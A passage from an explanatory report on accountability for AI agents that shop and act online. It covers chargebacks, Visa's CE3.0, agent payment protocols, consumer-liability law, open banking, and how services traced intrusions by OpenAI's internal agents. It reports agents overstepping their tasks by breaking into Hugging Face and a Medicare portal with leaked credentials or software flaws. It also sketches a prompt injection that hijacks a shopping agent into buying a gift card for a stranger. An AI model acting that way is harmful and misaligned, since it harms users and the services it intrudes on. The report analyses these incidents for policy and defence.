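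At checkout, the shop sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, which passes them through the network to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines the payment within seconds. Later the issuer pays the acquirer, which pays the shop, and the $58 appears on the customer's bill. If she has saved her card with the shop, an agent logged in to her account can place an order without handling the card number.

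Card networks have added many checks to this process over the years. According to tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), these checks all aim to make the network more confident that the cardholder is present, and none accounts for software buying on an absent cardholder's instructions.

A chargeback reverses the payment. The customer complains to the issuer, which files a dispute with the network under a specific category. Visa's category for online fraud is condition 10.4. Visa's dispute guide (2024) lists separate conditions for complaints about the goods, including misrepresentation and cancelled merchandise.

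Who has to act depends on the category of the dispute. According to SeamlessChex, a payments company, Visa assigns liability in a fraud dispute as soon as the issuer files it, and the shop's acquirer then has 30 days to contest it. In a dispute about goods, Visa doesn't assign liability at the start, but it can rule on the case if the two sides still disagree at the end. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, gives the fee for a ruling as $600. That is about ten times the price of the lamp, so most small disputes have to end before a ruling.

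The floor lamp doesn't fit either category well. The customer did ask for a lamp, so it is hard to call the order fraud, and the shop described the floor lamp correctly and delivered it. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) places such cases between "not as described" and buyer's remorse. But if the customer tells her bank that she didn't buy the lamp, the bank may well file the dispute as fraud.

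### Visa's test for a doubtful fraud claim

Some cardholders report purchases as fraud that they made themselves. Since April 2023, a shop has been able to answer such claims with a set of criteria called Compelling Evidence 3.0 (CE3.0), which compares the disputed order with the customer's earlier ones. Visa (2023) set out the main conditions:

- The shop needs two earlier purchases, made 120 to 365 days before the issuer's dispute, that the cardholder did not dispute.
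- At least two of four details must match between those purchases and the disputed one: the customer's login, the delivery address, the IP address, and the device ID or fingerprint.
- One of the matching details must be the IP address or the device.

Chargebacks911, another company that handles disputes for merchants, gave the same criteria in November 2026. If the shop meets them, the issuer bears the loss instead of the shop.

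If the customer's bank files the dispute on 20 November 2026, purchases made between 20 November 2025 and 23 July 2026 can count toward the history the shop needs. The customer bought light bulbs on 10 February and a lampshade on 3 May, both on her laptop at home, so the shop has that history.

The shop can use this evidence before the dispute becomes a chargeback. According to Verifi's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 (CE3.0) in the Pre-dispute and Pre-arbitration Environments*, Visa picks two to five suitable earlier purchases, and the shop supplies their details to the issuer. If the shop doesn't do this in time, it can send the evidence later through its acquirer. Since October 2025, Visa has also applied the test automatically in the United States to payments that go through Visa Secure, its system for checking a cardholder's identity online.

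Visa widened the test twice in 2026. Chargeflow's *Visa Compelling Evidence 3.0 Explained* (2022, since updated) reports that from 18 April shops could also challenge a fraud report when no dispute followed. From 24 October, purchases at several merchants could count as history, whereas Visa's previous guidance required both past purchases to come from the same merchant. A shop may now have evidence even about a first-time customer.

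### One order from a laptop, one from a data centre

CE3.0 gives different results for the same floor lamp, depending on where the agent's browser runs.

| Detail that Visa compares | Agent in her own browser | Cloud browser agent | Thief with only her card number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Match | Match | No match |
| Delivery address | Match | Match | Usually no match |
| IP address | Match | No match | No match |
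| Device | Match | No match | No match |
| Meets the test | Yes | No | No |

If the agent works in the customer's own browser, all four details match, just as they would if she had clicked the button herself or had read and approved the order. The test shows that her browser placed the order. This is good evidence that the buyer wasn't a thief in another city, but it doesn't show whether an agent misread "reading lamp".

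The result is still reasonable for this lamp. She received it, and Visa's general definition of compelling evidence, which Chargeflow quotes, includes proof that the cardholder received the goods. The shop also sold the item specified in the order.

The result is much worse if planted text on a malicious page tricks the agent into, for example, buying a $400 gift card and sending it to a stranger. The delivery address no longer matches, but the login, the IP address and the device do, so the shop still meets the test. The customer received nothing, and her bank has a record suggesting that she made the purchase.

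A cloud browser agent causes the opposite problem. Her login and address match, but the test also requires another kind of detail, which doesn't match because the request came from the operator's computer. If the operator uses residential proxies, the IP address belongs to someone else's household. A customer who was happy with her lamp could therefore claim fraud, and the shop would lack its quickest way to rebut the claim. It could still send other evidence, such as proof of delivery to her home, but the issuer would have more discretion to reject it.

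A customer who always uses a cloud agent might slowly build up a matching history. If the agent makes its first two purchases on 1 November and 1 December, both are old enough to count only in a dispute filed on or after 31 March. The agent's address or fingerprint must also have stayed the same, which isn't guaranteed.

A match between two orders might be weak evidence that the same customer placed both. An operator can run thousands of customers' browsers on similar machines behind the same IP addresses, so the orders could match because they came from the same product. CE3.0 works best when a device belongs to one person or household.

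A cloud agent's order may also fail before anyone can dispute it. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that older fraud systems already block legitimate agents because they flag unusual devices and inconsistent sessions. Shops therefore get their best fraud evidence from agents that run in customers' own browsers, which are also the agents they find hardest to recognise.

### What four payment schemes sign and record

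Card networks and AI companies have developed ways for an agent to pay without posing as its user. They differ in what they prove.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses Web Bot Auth signatures to identify an agent to a shop. According to Eco, a payments company, the shop checks each signature against Visa's directory of agents' keys, and the protocol doesn't move any money. Visa lists three kinds of information that an agent can send. "Agent intent" indicates that a trusted agent intends to look at or buy a specific product. "Consumer recognition" indicates whether the customer has an account or has dealt with the shop before. The third kind is payment details.

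Consumer recognition might restore some of the lost fraud evidence. Finextra, a financial technology site, gives a loyalty number and a device identifier as examples of data that can identify a customer. If the cloud agent passed on an identifier that the shop already held from the customer's laptop, the shop could link the order to her. It is doubtful whether her bank should count that as a matching device, since the laptop didn't place the order.

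Agent intent describes what the agent is trying to do, not what the customer asked for. Visa handles the customer's request in a separate platform, Visa Intelligent Commerce, where the customer approves instructions. Visa checks that the agent's request for payment credentials matches those instructions, then that the shop's request for payment matches the agent's. These checks could stop a $75 charge when the limit is $60. They would stop the purchase of a floor lamp only if the instructions were detailed enough to exclude one.

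Mastercard's Agent Pay admits registered agents and gives them tokens that stand in for the card number. In March 2026, Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Chargeflow describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the customer's identity, her intent and the agent's action. Each party can see only part of the transaction data, so a shop doesn't have to learn everything the customer told her agent.

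Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the most detailed record of the four. Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate, which secures what the customer is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate. Each leads to a receipt, and the mandates and receipts can all serve as evidence in a dispute. Older descriptions use the previous version's names, "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate".

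The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, covers the checkout between the customer, the agent and the shop. Its Shared Payment Token lets an agent pay without exposing the card details. According to eMarketer's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance*, the protocol powered Instant Checkout, a way to buy inside ChatGPT, in October 2025. The token itself would be of little help in a dispute over the wrong lamp, because it doesn't record what the customer wanted.

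| Scheme | What it vouches for | Record of the customer's wishes | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent | The agent's aim, not her request | Available to merchants |
| Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | The registered agent and the customer | Intent linked to the agent's action | Agent Pay expanded in September; Verifiable Intent is an open specification |
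| AP2 | The order and the payment | A signed order, or limits signed in advance | Version 0.2, still in development |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment credential | The checkout | Open source |

Few people have used these schemes so far. Chargeflow reports that in December 2025 Visa counted hundreds of real purchases by agents in controlled pilots. In July 2026, Visa announced purchases at independent European merchants, each secured with a passkey. TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, counted more than 30 issuing banks but only four merchants.

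On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The Wallet is available first to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, who approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but hasn't said when, so customers are still present for each Wallet purchase. However, a browser agent can already use a saved card without any of these schemes.

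### The floor lamp under a signed mandate

How much AP2 would help depends on when the customer signs. If she is present, the shop creates a checkout that lists the floor lamp and its price, and she signs for that order. According to Eco, the agent then sends the signed Payment Mandate to the company that holds her payment details and receives a payment credential. The agent gives the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which confirms that the order is the one it created.

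In that case, the shop has good evidence. The customer may have approved the order without noticing the word "floor", but people make the same mistake when they shop without an agent. The record doesn't depend on her laptop or IP address, so it is equally good evidence when the agent runs in the cloud.

If she wants the agent to buy later without asking, she signs limits instead of an order. The checkout limits can include the shops and items she allows. For the payment, Eco lists a budget, an amount range, allowed payees and cards, a date range, and how often the agent may buy. The banks also learn that she was absent. PayPal explains that in the earlier version, the Payment Mandate shows the issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

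Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a brass lamp "for my desk", and the signed limits are "brass lamp, up to $60, shop.example, by 31 October". The agent buys a floor lamp that meets all of them. The record proves that the agent stayed within its limits, but "for my desk" was lost when somebody, probably the agent, turned her request into a mandate. To show the mistake, she would need her original words, which are in the operator's records.

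TinyFish lists evidence that the networks' public dispute guides don't provide for, including what the mandate contained, how the agent interpreted its limits and why it chose one option over another. A language model's explanation of its own choice may be unreliable, so I would give more weight to the original instruction and the product page than to the agent's account.

A mandate is more useful when the agent breaks a limit. If it had paid $75, anyone could see the error by comparing the two mandates with the charge, and the company issuing the credential should have refused. AP2 still leaves the consequences to others and, by its own description, supplies evidence that helps payment networks establish principles for accountability.

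### Visa's rule and American Express's promise

Visa has published a rule on responsibility. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow's summary of the 24 October edition, section 4.1.23 covers companies called Agentic Payment Providers. They must get the cardholder's consent and verify their identity before storing a card or acting on payment instructions. The instructions must have an expiry date, and the agent may use only criteria that the cardholder defined.

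The same section makes the cardholder responsible for anything the provider does. The wording TinyFish quotes is "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". If the floor lamp's buyer used such a provider, her bank could therefore treat the order as her own.

If the agent ignores her criteria, the provider has broken its duty, but she is still responsible for the purchase. The only penalty in Chargeflow's summary is that Visa may disqualify the provider, which wouldn't return her $58. The October edition contains no dispute procedure for agent purchases, although PPC Land had reported that Visa was developing dispute and fraud rules for them.

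The Visa clause may not cover browser agents. An agent that clicks "Buy" with a card saved at the shop never stores the card and takes no part in Visa's scheme, so its operator may not be an Agentic Payment Provider. In any case, Visa's rules govern banks and payment companies and can't remove a customer's legal rights.

Visa also requires the order confirmation to stay available for at least 120 days. Under CE3.0, a purchase can count as history only after 120 days, so a provider could delete its confirmation just as the purchase becomes useful evidence. A shop that wants to rely on agents' orders as evidence needs to keep its own copies for at least a year.

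The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that American Express promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network. American Express issues many of its own cards, so it can make that promise more easily than Visa, which would have to persuade thousands of banks to pay. The promise doesn't cover an unregistered agent in the customer's browser.

In its published principles, Mastercard asks for clear intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent. According to Chargeflow, the principles don't settle who is liable. Chargeflow also cites an analysis in which the payment processor Worldpay found no settled rule for cases where an agent misreads an order.

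### Why "unauthorized" fits an agent's mistake poorly

Network rules mainly divide losses between the issuer and the shop. In the United States, federal regulations govern how much of a loss the issuer can pass on to the customer. Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and transfers from bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. An issuer could therefore lose a dispute under CE3.0 and still have to refund its customer.

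Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. Under Regulation Z, whoever made the purchase must also have lacked implied or apparent authority, meaning that they did not reasonably seem to have permission.

| | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Most she can lose if the use was unauthorized | $50 if she reports within two business days, up to $500 after that, and no limit on later transfers if she misses the 60-day window | $50 |
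| If the use was authorised | The full amount | The full amount |

The floor lamp purchase fails this test for several reasons. The customer told the agent to buy a lamp, so it had some authority. She received a lamp, which is some benefit even if she dislikes it. And if the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Comet under hacking law, she may have initiated the payment herself.

The consumer is no better protected if the agent counts as a person. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees both regulations, has published an official interpretation of Regulation E that covers consumers who give their card to someone such as a relative or co-worker. If that person spends more than agreed, the consumer is liable for all of it until she tells her bank that the person may no longer use the card. Under this interpretation, she would be liable for the full $75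 if her agent paid that instead of $60.

The interpretation also means that disconnecting an agent may not end the customer's liability for its purchases. She could revoke the agent's access at the shop or delete her account with the operator, but neither step notifies her bank. If the agent could still use her debit card, she might remain liable until she told the bank.

How much she loses on the gift card depends on the classification. If she paid the $400 by debit card and reported it within two business days, she would lose at most $50 if the payment was unauthorized, but all $400 if a court treated the hijacked agent like the nephew. That comparison seems poor, because the agent was following a stranger's instructions and she gained nothing. These facts also make her claim much stronger than the one for the floor lamp.

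Nobody has settled who answers for a purchase an agent made. In November 2026, Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. It reports that the law firm Fenwick and the Consumer Bankers Association have raised the question under Regulation E, and that the association finds "apparent authority" just as unclear. In March, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the CFPB to ensure that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. But Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents. He also warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame.

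Treating every mistaken agent purchase as unauthorized would protect customers, but it would make banks pay for errors they can't see or prevent. False claims would also be easy, since customers could blame an agent for purchases they regretted. The operator chose the model and could improve it, yet neither regulation's test makes the operator bear the loss. A customer who wanted the operator to pay would have to rely on the operator's terms or on general consumer law.

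### Consent and returns in Europe

The European Union's Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The United Kingdom kept the same test in its 2017 regulations. Someone else can start a payment for the payer, so an agent doesn't need its own legal status. The hard question is whether the customer's consent covered a particular purchase.

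Under the EU's payment services directive (PSD2), if a customer didn't authorise a payment, her bank usually has to refund her unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The directive also says that a record of the card's use isn't necessarily enough to prove she authorised the payment. This suits agents better than Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 (CE3.0) rules, because a matching laptop wouldn't automatically defeat her claim. Visa's passkey payments in Europe give banks stronger evidence, since they link each transaction to a verified user and her instruction. But if she approved only "a lamp under $60", she and the bank still have to argue about what that instruction meant.

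EU shoppers often have a simpler remedy, because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The customer could then return the floor lamp without proving that anyone made a mistake, though she might have to pay the postage, and by November she would have missed the deadline. American federal law has no general equivalent for online orders, so shoppers there depend more on the shop's own return policy.

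On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, whose Article 26 covers agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Chargeflow, a consumer would choose at first use whether to confirm every contract, some, or none. She could set a price above which the agent has to ask. She would keep her consumer rights even if she chose to confirm none. An agent provider that earns money for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, would have to tell her and get her confirmation.

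Her confirmation setting would be useful evidence. If she had chosen to confirm every contract and the agent ordered the lamp without asking, the provider would be clearly at fault. If she had chosen no confirmation, buying the lamp would probably be within the agent's mandate. Article 26 leaves the contract's validity to national law and doesn't cover financial services. It is still a proposal, which the European Parliament and member states can change, and it would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

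The British Treasury has also asked whether the rules for consent and liability need to change for agents. Its consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury hadn't responded by mid-November.

### Figures on disputes

There is plenty of advice about disputes over agents' purchases but very little data. ChannelX's *I didn't buy that, my AI did* (2026) reports a warning from Chargebacks911, which sells help with chargebacks and gains customers if merchants expect more chargebacks. Evidora (2026), another vendor, describes a hypothetical customer who successfully disputes running shoes that her agent bought.

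Most of the available figures cover card payments in general. TechRound cites a Mastercard report, based on research by Datos Insights, that forecasts 24% growth in chargebacks from 2025. Chargeflow cites the security company Arkose Labs, which found that 17.7% of checkout sessions in the third quarter of 2026 were card testing or payment fraud. Both figures come from industry, and neither measures how often customers dispute purchases their agents made.

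Visa's pilots were too small to provide the missing evidence about disputes. If they included 500 purchases and customers disputed one in a hundred, there would be only five cases to study. People in a controlled pilot also know what they are testing, unlike a customer who receives a lamp she didn't expect.

Counting will stay difficult while payment records don't mark agents. TinyFish found no agent-specific dispute code in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides. EMVCo, the standards body that the card networks own, published a draft framework for agent payments in September 2026 and may next consider an indicator for agent transactions. Mastercard is testing a score in the United States that estimates the likelihood that an agent started a payment. An indicator would work for agents that declare themselves, but the networks, like websites, would have to guess when an agent is using a saved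 card in its owner's browser.

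## How did services learn in 2026 that agents had acted on them?

A shop usually learns of a wrong order when the customer complains. When an agent reads files it shouldn't, there may be no one to complain, so the service has to detect the access itself or wait for the agent's operator to report it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, detected an attack by AI agents in July 2026 but didn't know whose they were until OpenAI recognised them as its own. An Australian government agency did not notice when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in June, and learned about it from an email about 12 weeks later.

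Unlike the shopping assistants in the earlier examples, these agents were run internally by OpenAI, without the usual safeguards of its public products, and they broke into computer systems. But both cases have detailed public timelines that show how long a service may wait to find out who is responsible.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents got in | Users' login credentials exposed online, then software flaws | A public reporting page, with no account |
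| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| Service noticed | Week of 13 July | Not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI linked it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the service | 20 July | 10 September |
| Service knew whose agent it was | 20 July | 11 September |
| Public announcement | 16 July, with no operator named; 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September, by the Prime Minister |
| Days from break-in to knowing whose agent it was | 9 | 84 |

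The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States.

### Nine days at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports an intrusion that the company detected earlier that week, when its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several suspicious signals. Hugging Face could tell that the attack was automated because it involved thousands of actions spread over many short-lived computing environments. But it didn't know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a commercial model or an open one that anybody could run.

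Hugging Face then used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own computers.

Some of the evidence came from the attacking agent's own logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later account in which Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that the agent had used. The reconstruction begins on 9 July, two days before the date OpenAI gives for the break-in, so the wait could also be counted as 11 days.

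On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two days later about odd activity on the company's internal systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

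In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert was internal, but OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face only by comparing findings with Hugging Face. The server name alone wouldn't have shown Hugging Face that OpenAI was the source, because OpenAI might have been another victim of the same attacker.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore covers the attack but not the following week, when OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out who was responsible. It also leaves out the earlier weeks in which OpenAI missed or failed to act on several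 signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts at four other services. In two of the accounts they only read data, and they used the other two to store data or relay traffic. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners directly. Those services would presumably have seen a valid login by the account holder, much as the lamp shop sees customer 70418 when an agent works in her session.

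### Eighty-four days at Services Australia

The second case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, run by Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government gave parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

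OpenAI explained in its email to Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, "without a private account or password". The portal's records therefore couldn't link the agent's actions to a user.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company learned of the Australian breaches while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack became public. So Hugging Face's alarm probably helped reveal the Medicare case as well.

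At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's security team found the email during a daily check of the inbox at 2:12 p.m. the next day, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email was sent. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, made the case public on 24 September and said officials didn't believe OpenAI's agent had accessed personal information (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)).

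At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users hadn't intended. It isn't clear how many of them had already noticed the incidents.

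Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had such cases. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. It told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

### No agent identified itself

No agent in either timeline presented a key or signature that identified it as an agent. The agents at Hugging Face used other people's credentials, and those at the Medicare portal used none. An API audit log would at best have led Hugging Face to the user whose credential had leaked. Signing wouldn't have helped much either, because an operator signs the traffic it means to send, and these agents had reached the internet by routes OpenAI hadn't intended. In both cases, the evidence linking the agents to OpenAI came from OpenAI's own records, with help from Hugging Face's findings in July.

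Two cases are too few to show how long attribution usually takes. Public timelines also cover only break-ins that someone has found, so they may leave out the longest delays.

The Medicare delay had three parts, which need different remedies. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 days to send the email. Services Australia took one more day to read it.

### Searching an operator's records by target

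An operator could index its agents' requests by destination, with the time and run number of each. Suppose the lamp shop finds that somebody opened hundreds of order pages between 2:00 and 2:10 one morning and asks CloudHelper whether its agents were involved. With such an index, CloudHelper can look up shop.example and answer within minutes instead of reading through all its runs.

OpenAI is now using AI models to help review around 50 petabytes of data, going back to November 2025, for possible incidents. In October it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 graphics processors on the review.

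If OpenAI had been able to search its records for Hugging Face on 16 July, when the attack became public, it might have found its own agents up to four days sooner. But those records presumably contain many legitimate visits, because OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer. The agents also relayed some of their traffic through other services, so a log of destinations might list the relay instead of Hugging Face. A useful search would have to cover the agents' commands and messages too.

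An index helps less when the service hasn't noticed anything, because nobody knows what to search for. An operator could look at every visit to a government website, but on most visits the agent only reads public pages. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to review the agent's actions on the site soon after each run to shorten the 54 days by much.

If the agents work for customers, an index like this would also record every site they had visited. CloudHelper could limit the harm to privacy by answering only a shop that proves it controls the domain in question, and by giving it a run number but not the customer's instructions. It would still have to keep the index long enough, because an index deleted after 30 days would not have helped in a case that took 54 days to surface.

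### A contact channel

Hugging Face and OpenAI were in touch from 17 July but discussed the wrong question for three days. Hugging Face's public notice described the attack in general terms and gave an email address for reports, but didn't list server names or accounts that other companies could check against their own records. OpenAI might have recognised its server name or the storage account at once if the notice had included them, but it isn't clear whether Hugging Face had found them by then.

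Publishing such details can warn an attacker and embarrass the owners of stolen accounts. A private channel between services and the large operators would avoid most of that, but it wouldn't reach somebody running an open model on rented computers, a possibility Hugging Face couldn't rule out in July.

Services Australia already had a channel, and a faster one would have let its security staff know only about a day and a half sooner. It might have done more to shorten the nine days the news took to reach senior officials. OpenAI also seems to have had better contacts than the public inbox. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, a republished news story, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before OpenAI formally notified the government. Kwon told the hearing that the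 company should use "all the right channels" so that several parts of government hear about an incident.

### A duty to notify

The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email are the hardest part of the delay to defend. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that it's better to tell people early with partial information. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. In its August report, OpenAI had already promised to clarify who decides about notifying affected parties, though only "where appropriate".

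That promise is still voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notification is currently at their discretion and that they would welcome a duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech television report that cites Reuters.

By December 2026, Australia had proposed a duty to report AI incidents but had not made it law. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered into the Medicare case. One asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), though The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator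 after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents the duty as decided. The government plans to put an AI bill to parliament in 2027 that would create a regulator able to test models and impose large penalties. It will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm.

HeadTopics reports that the government would require companies to inform affected parties within a set period, but hasn't decided how long. A three-day limit would have moved OpenAI's email from 10 September to 15 August, 26 days earlier. Services Australia would still have waited 57 days after the break-in, because the three days would have started only when OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so the limit would have made no difference there.

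The bill will also have to specify who gets the report. If an operator has to tell only a regulator, the affected service may be no better off unless the regulator passes the report on quickly.

A deadline that starts when the operator finds out could also discourage it from looking. A company that spends $500,000 a day reviewing old runs will have more to report than one that reviews nothing. Australia seems aware of the problem, since HeadTopics says that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. That protection helps an operator that has already found something, but it gives a careless one little reason to look. A duty to review high-risk runs within a fixed time would address the longer part of the Medicare delay, but somebody would have to define which runs are high-risk, and OpenAI had asked the Medicare agent only to research medical spending.

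## What happened when banks had to choose between screens and APIs?

Australia's proposed reporting duty would apply after an agent has caused trouble, but since September 2019 the European Union has required companies that access bank accounts for customers to identify themselves to the bank beforehand. The dispute behind the rule resembled the one between Amazon and Perplexity. Apps were logging in with customers' passwords, and banks had trouble telling the apps from the customers.

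### Shared passwords and copied screens

A customer with accounts at two banks may want one budgeting app to show all her spending. In the older method, she gives the app her username and password for each bank. A program then logs in to each bank's website as her and copies the figures from her account pages. This is called screen scraping. Carpenter (2021), testifying to Congress for the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an industry body that writes data-sharing standards, defined it as retrieving account information "with a user's provided login credentials". Many apps leave this work to a data aggregator, such as Plaid, which connects to many banks and passes the data on.

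The bank's log shows the customer logging in, much as the lamp shop's log does when an agent uses her session. PennyPlan needs only her transactions, but with her password it can open every page she can, and perhaps pay bills. In 2018, the US Treasury found "universal agreement" among banks, aggregators, app makers, consumer advocates and regulators that sharing logins was highly risky, according to a passage reproduced in a presentation by FDX (2020). Apps still used customers' logins because they had no other way to get data from a bank without an API.

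### Licences, certificates and a dedicated interface

The EU dealt with this in PSD2, the payment services directive whose consent test would apply to the floor lamp. PSD2 regulates two kinds of company. An account information service gathers a customer's data from several banks, as PennyPlan does. A payment initiation service starts a payment from the customer's account without a card. Both need authorisation from a national regulator. In return, a bank must give them access to the account when the customer consents, even without a contract, so in practice the bank can't charge them.

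The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the technical details. A bank can build a separate interface for these companies, usually an API, or let them use the one its customers use, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Final EU Guidelines on Contingency Mechanism*. Either way, the company must be able to identify itself.

PennyPlan identifies itself to the bank with a certificate, a signed electronic file that gives its authorisation number, role and regulator. The bank checks the certificate and asks the customer to prove her identity in the usual way. The bank can then record that PennyPlan, and not just the customer, read the account. Unlike a Web Bot Auth signature, the certificate also links the company to a licence that a regulator can withdraw.

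### Identified on the customer's own screens

Companies that depended on a bank's API worried about what would happen when it failed, so Article 33 of the regulation provides a fallback. Under the version that Britain kept, *Common and secure open standards of communication*, an outage may be presumed when five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds. Companies can then use the customer interface until the bank restores its API, according to the text quoted by the European Banking Authority.

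PennyPlan could then return to the ordinary website, under rules that the French bank Société Générale sets out for developers in SG Markets' *Fallback regulatory requirements*. Banks must make sure they can identify the companies that use this fallback. Those companies may take only the data their service needs, and they must log what they read and give the log to the regulator on request.

| Who is visiting | Interface | Does the bank know which company it is? | What limits its access? |
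|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Website | No company involved | Her own permissions |
| An app with her password | Website | No | Only her own permissions |
| A licensed company using the fallback | Website | Yes | The law, backed by a log |
| A licensed company using the API | API | Yes | The API and the law |

An app that logs in with the customer's password and a licensed company using the fallback can load the same pages, but the bank can identify only the licensed company. A service could therefore require agents to identify themselves without first building an API for them.

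This works because PennyPlan cooperates. If it left out its certificate, its visits would again look like the customer's, and the bank would have to rely on the uncertain detection methods that shops use. But PennyPlan would risk losing its licence, and with it access to every bank in the EU.

A bank can avoid building the fallback if its API is good enough. *Article 33 Contingency measures for a dedicated interface*, from the British financial regulator, the FCA, requires among other things that the API has been widely used for at least three months and that any problem is fixed quickly. A question submitted to the EBA, *Revocation of ASPSP's Exemption from the Contingency Mechanism*, concerns an exempt bank whose API stops customers from making payments for more than two weeks. Under the regulation, the bank loses its exemption after two weeks of failure and has up to two months to set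 up the fallback, so a payment company's customers could be without service for well over two months.

### Why the results disappointed

The Commission's review of PSD2 found that account information and payment initiation companies still faced "many unjustified obstacles", although the 2018 regulation had banned such obstacles and the EBA had published an opinion on them in June 2020. The complaints came largely from companies that wanted easier access, but the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) accepts that the obstacles were real and says they significantly held back this kind of access, usually called open banking.

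In an interview with Ifrim (2026) in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*, Scott McInnes, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, gave three reasons for the low take-up. Some interfaces were unreliable, gave incomplete data or made customers go through a tedious login. National regulators enforced the ban on obstacles slowly or not at all. Banks also had to build systems that mainly helped possible competitors, without being paid for it, so many did the minimum.

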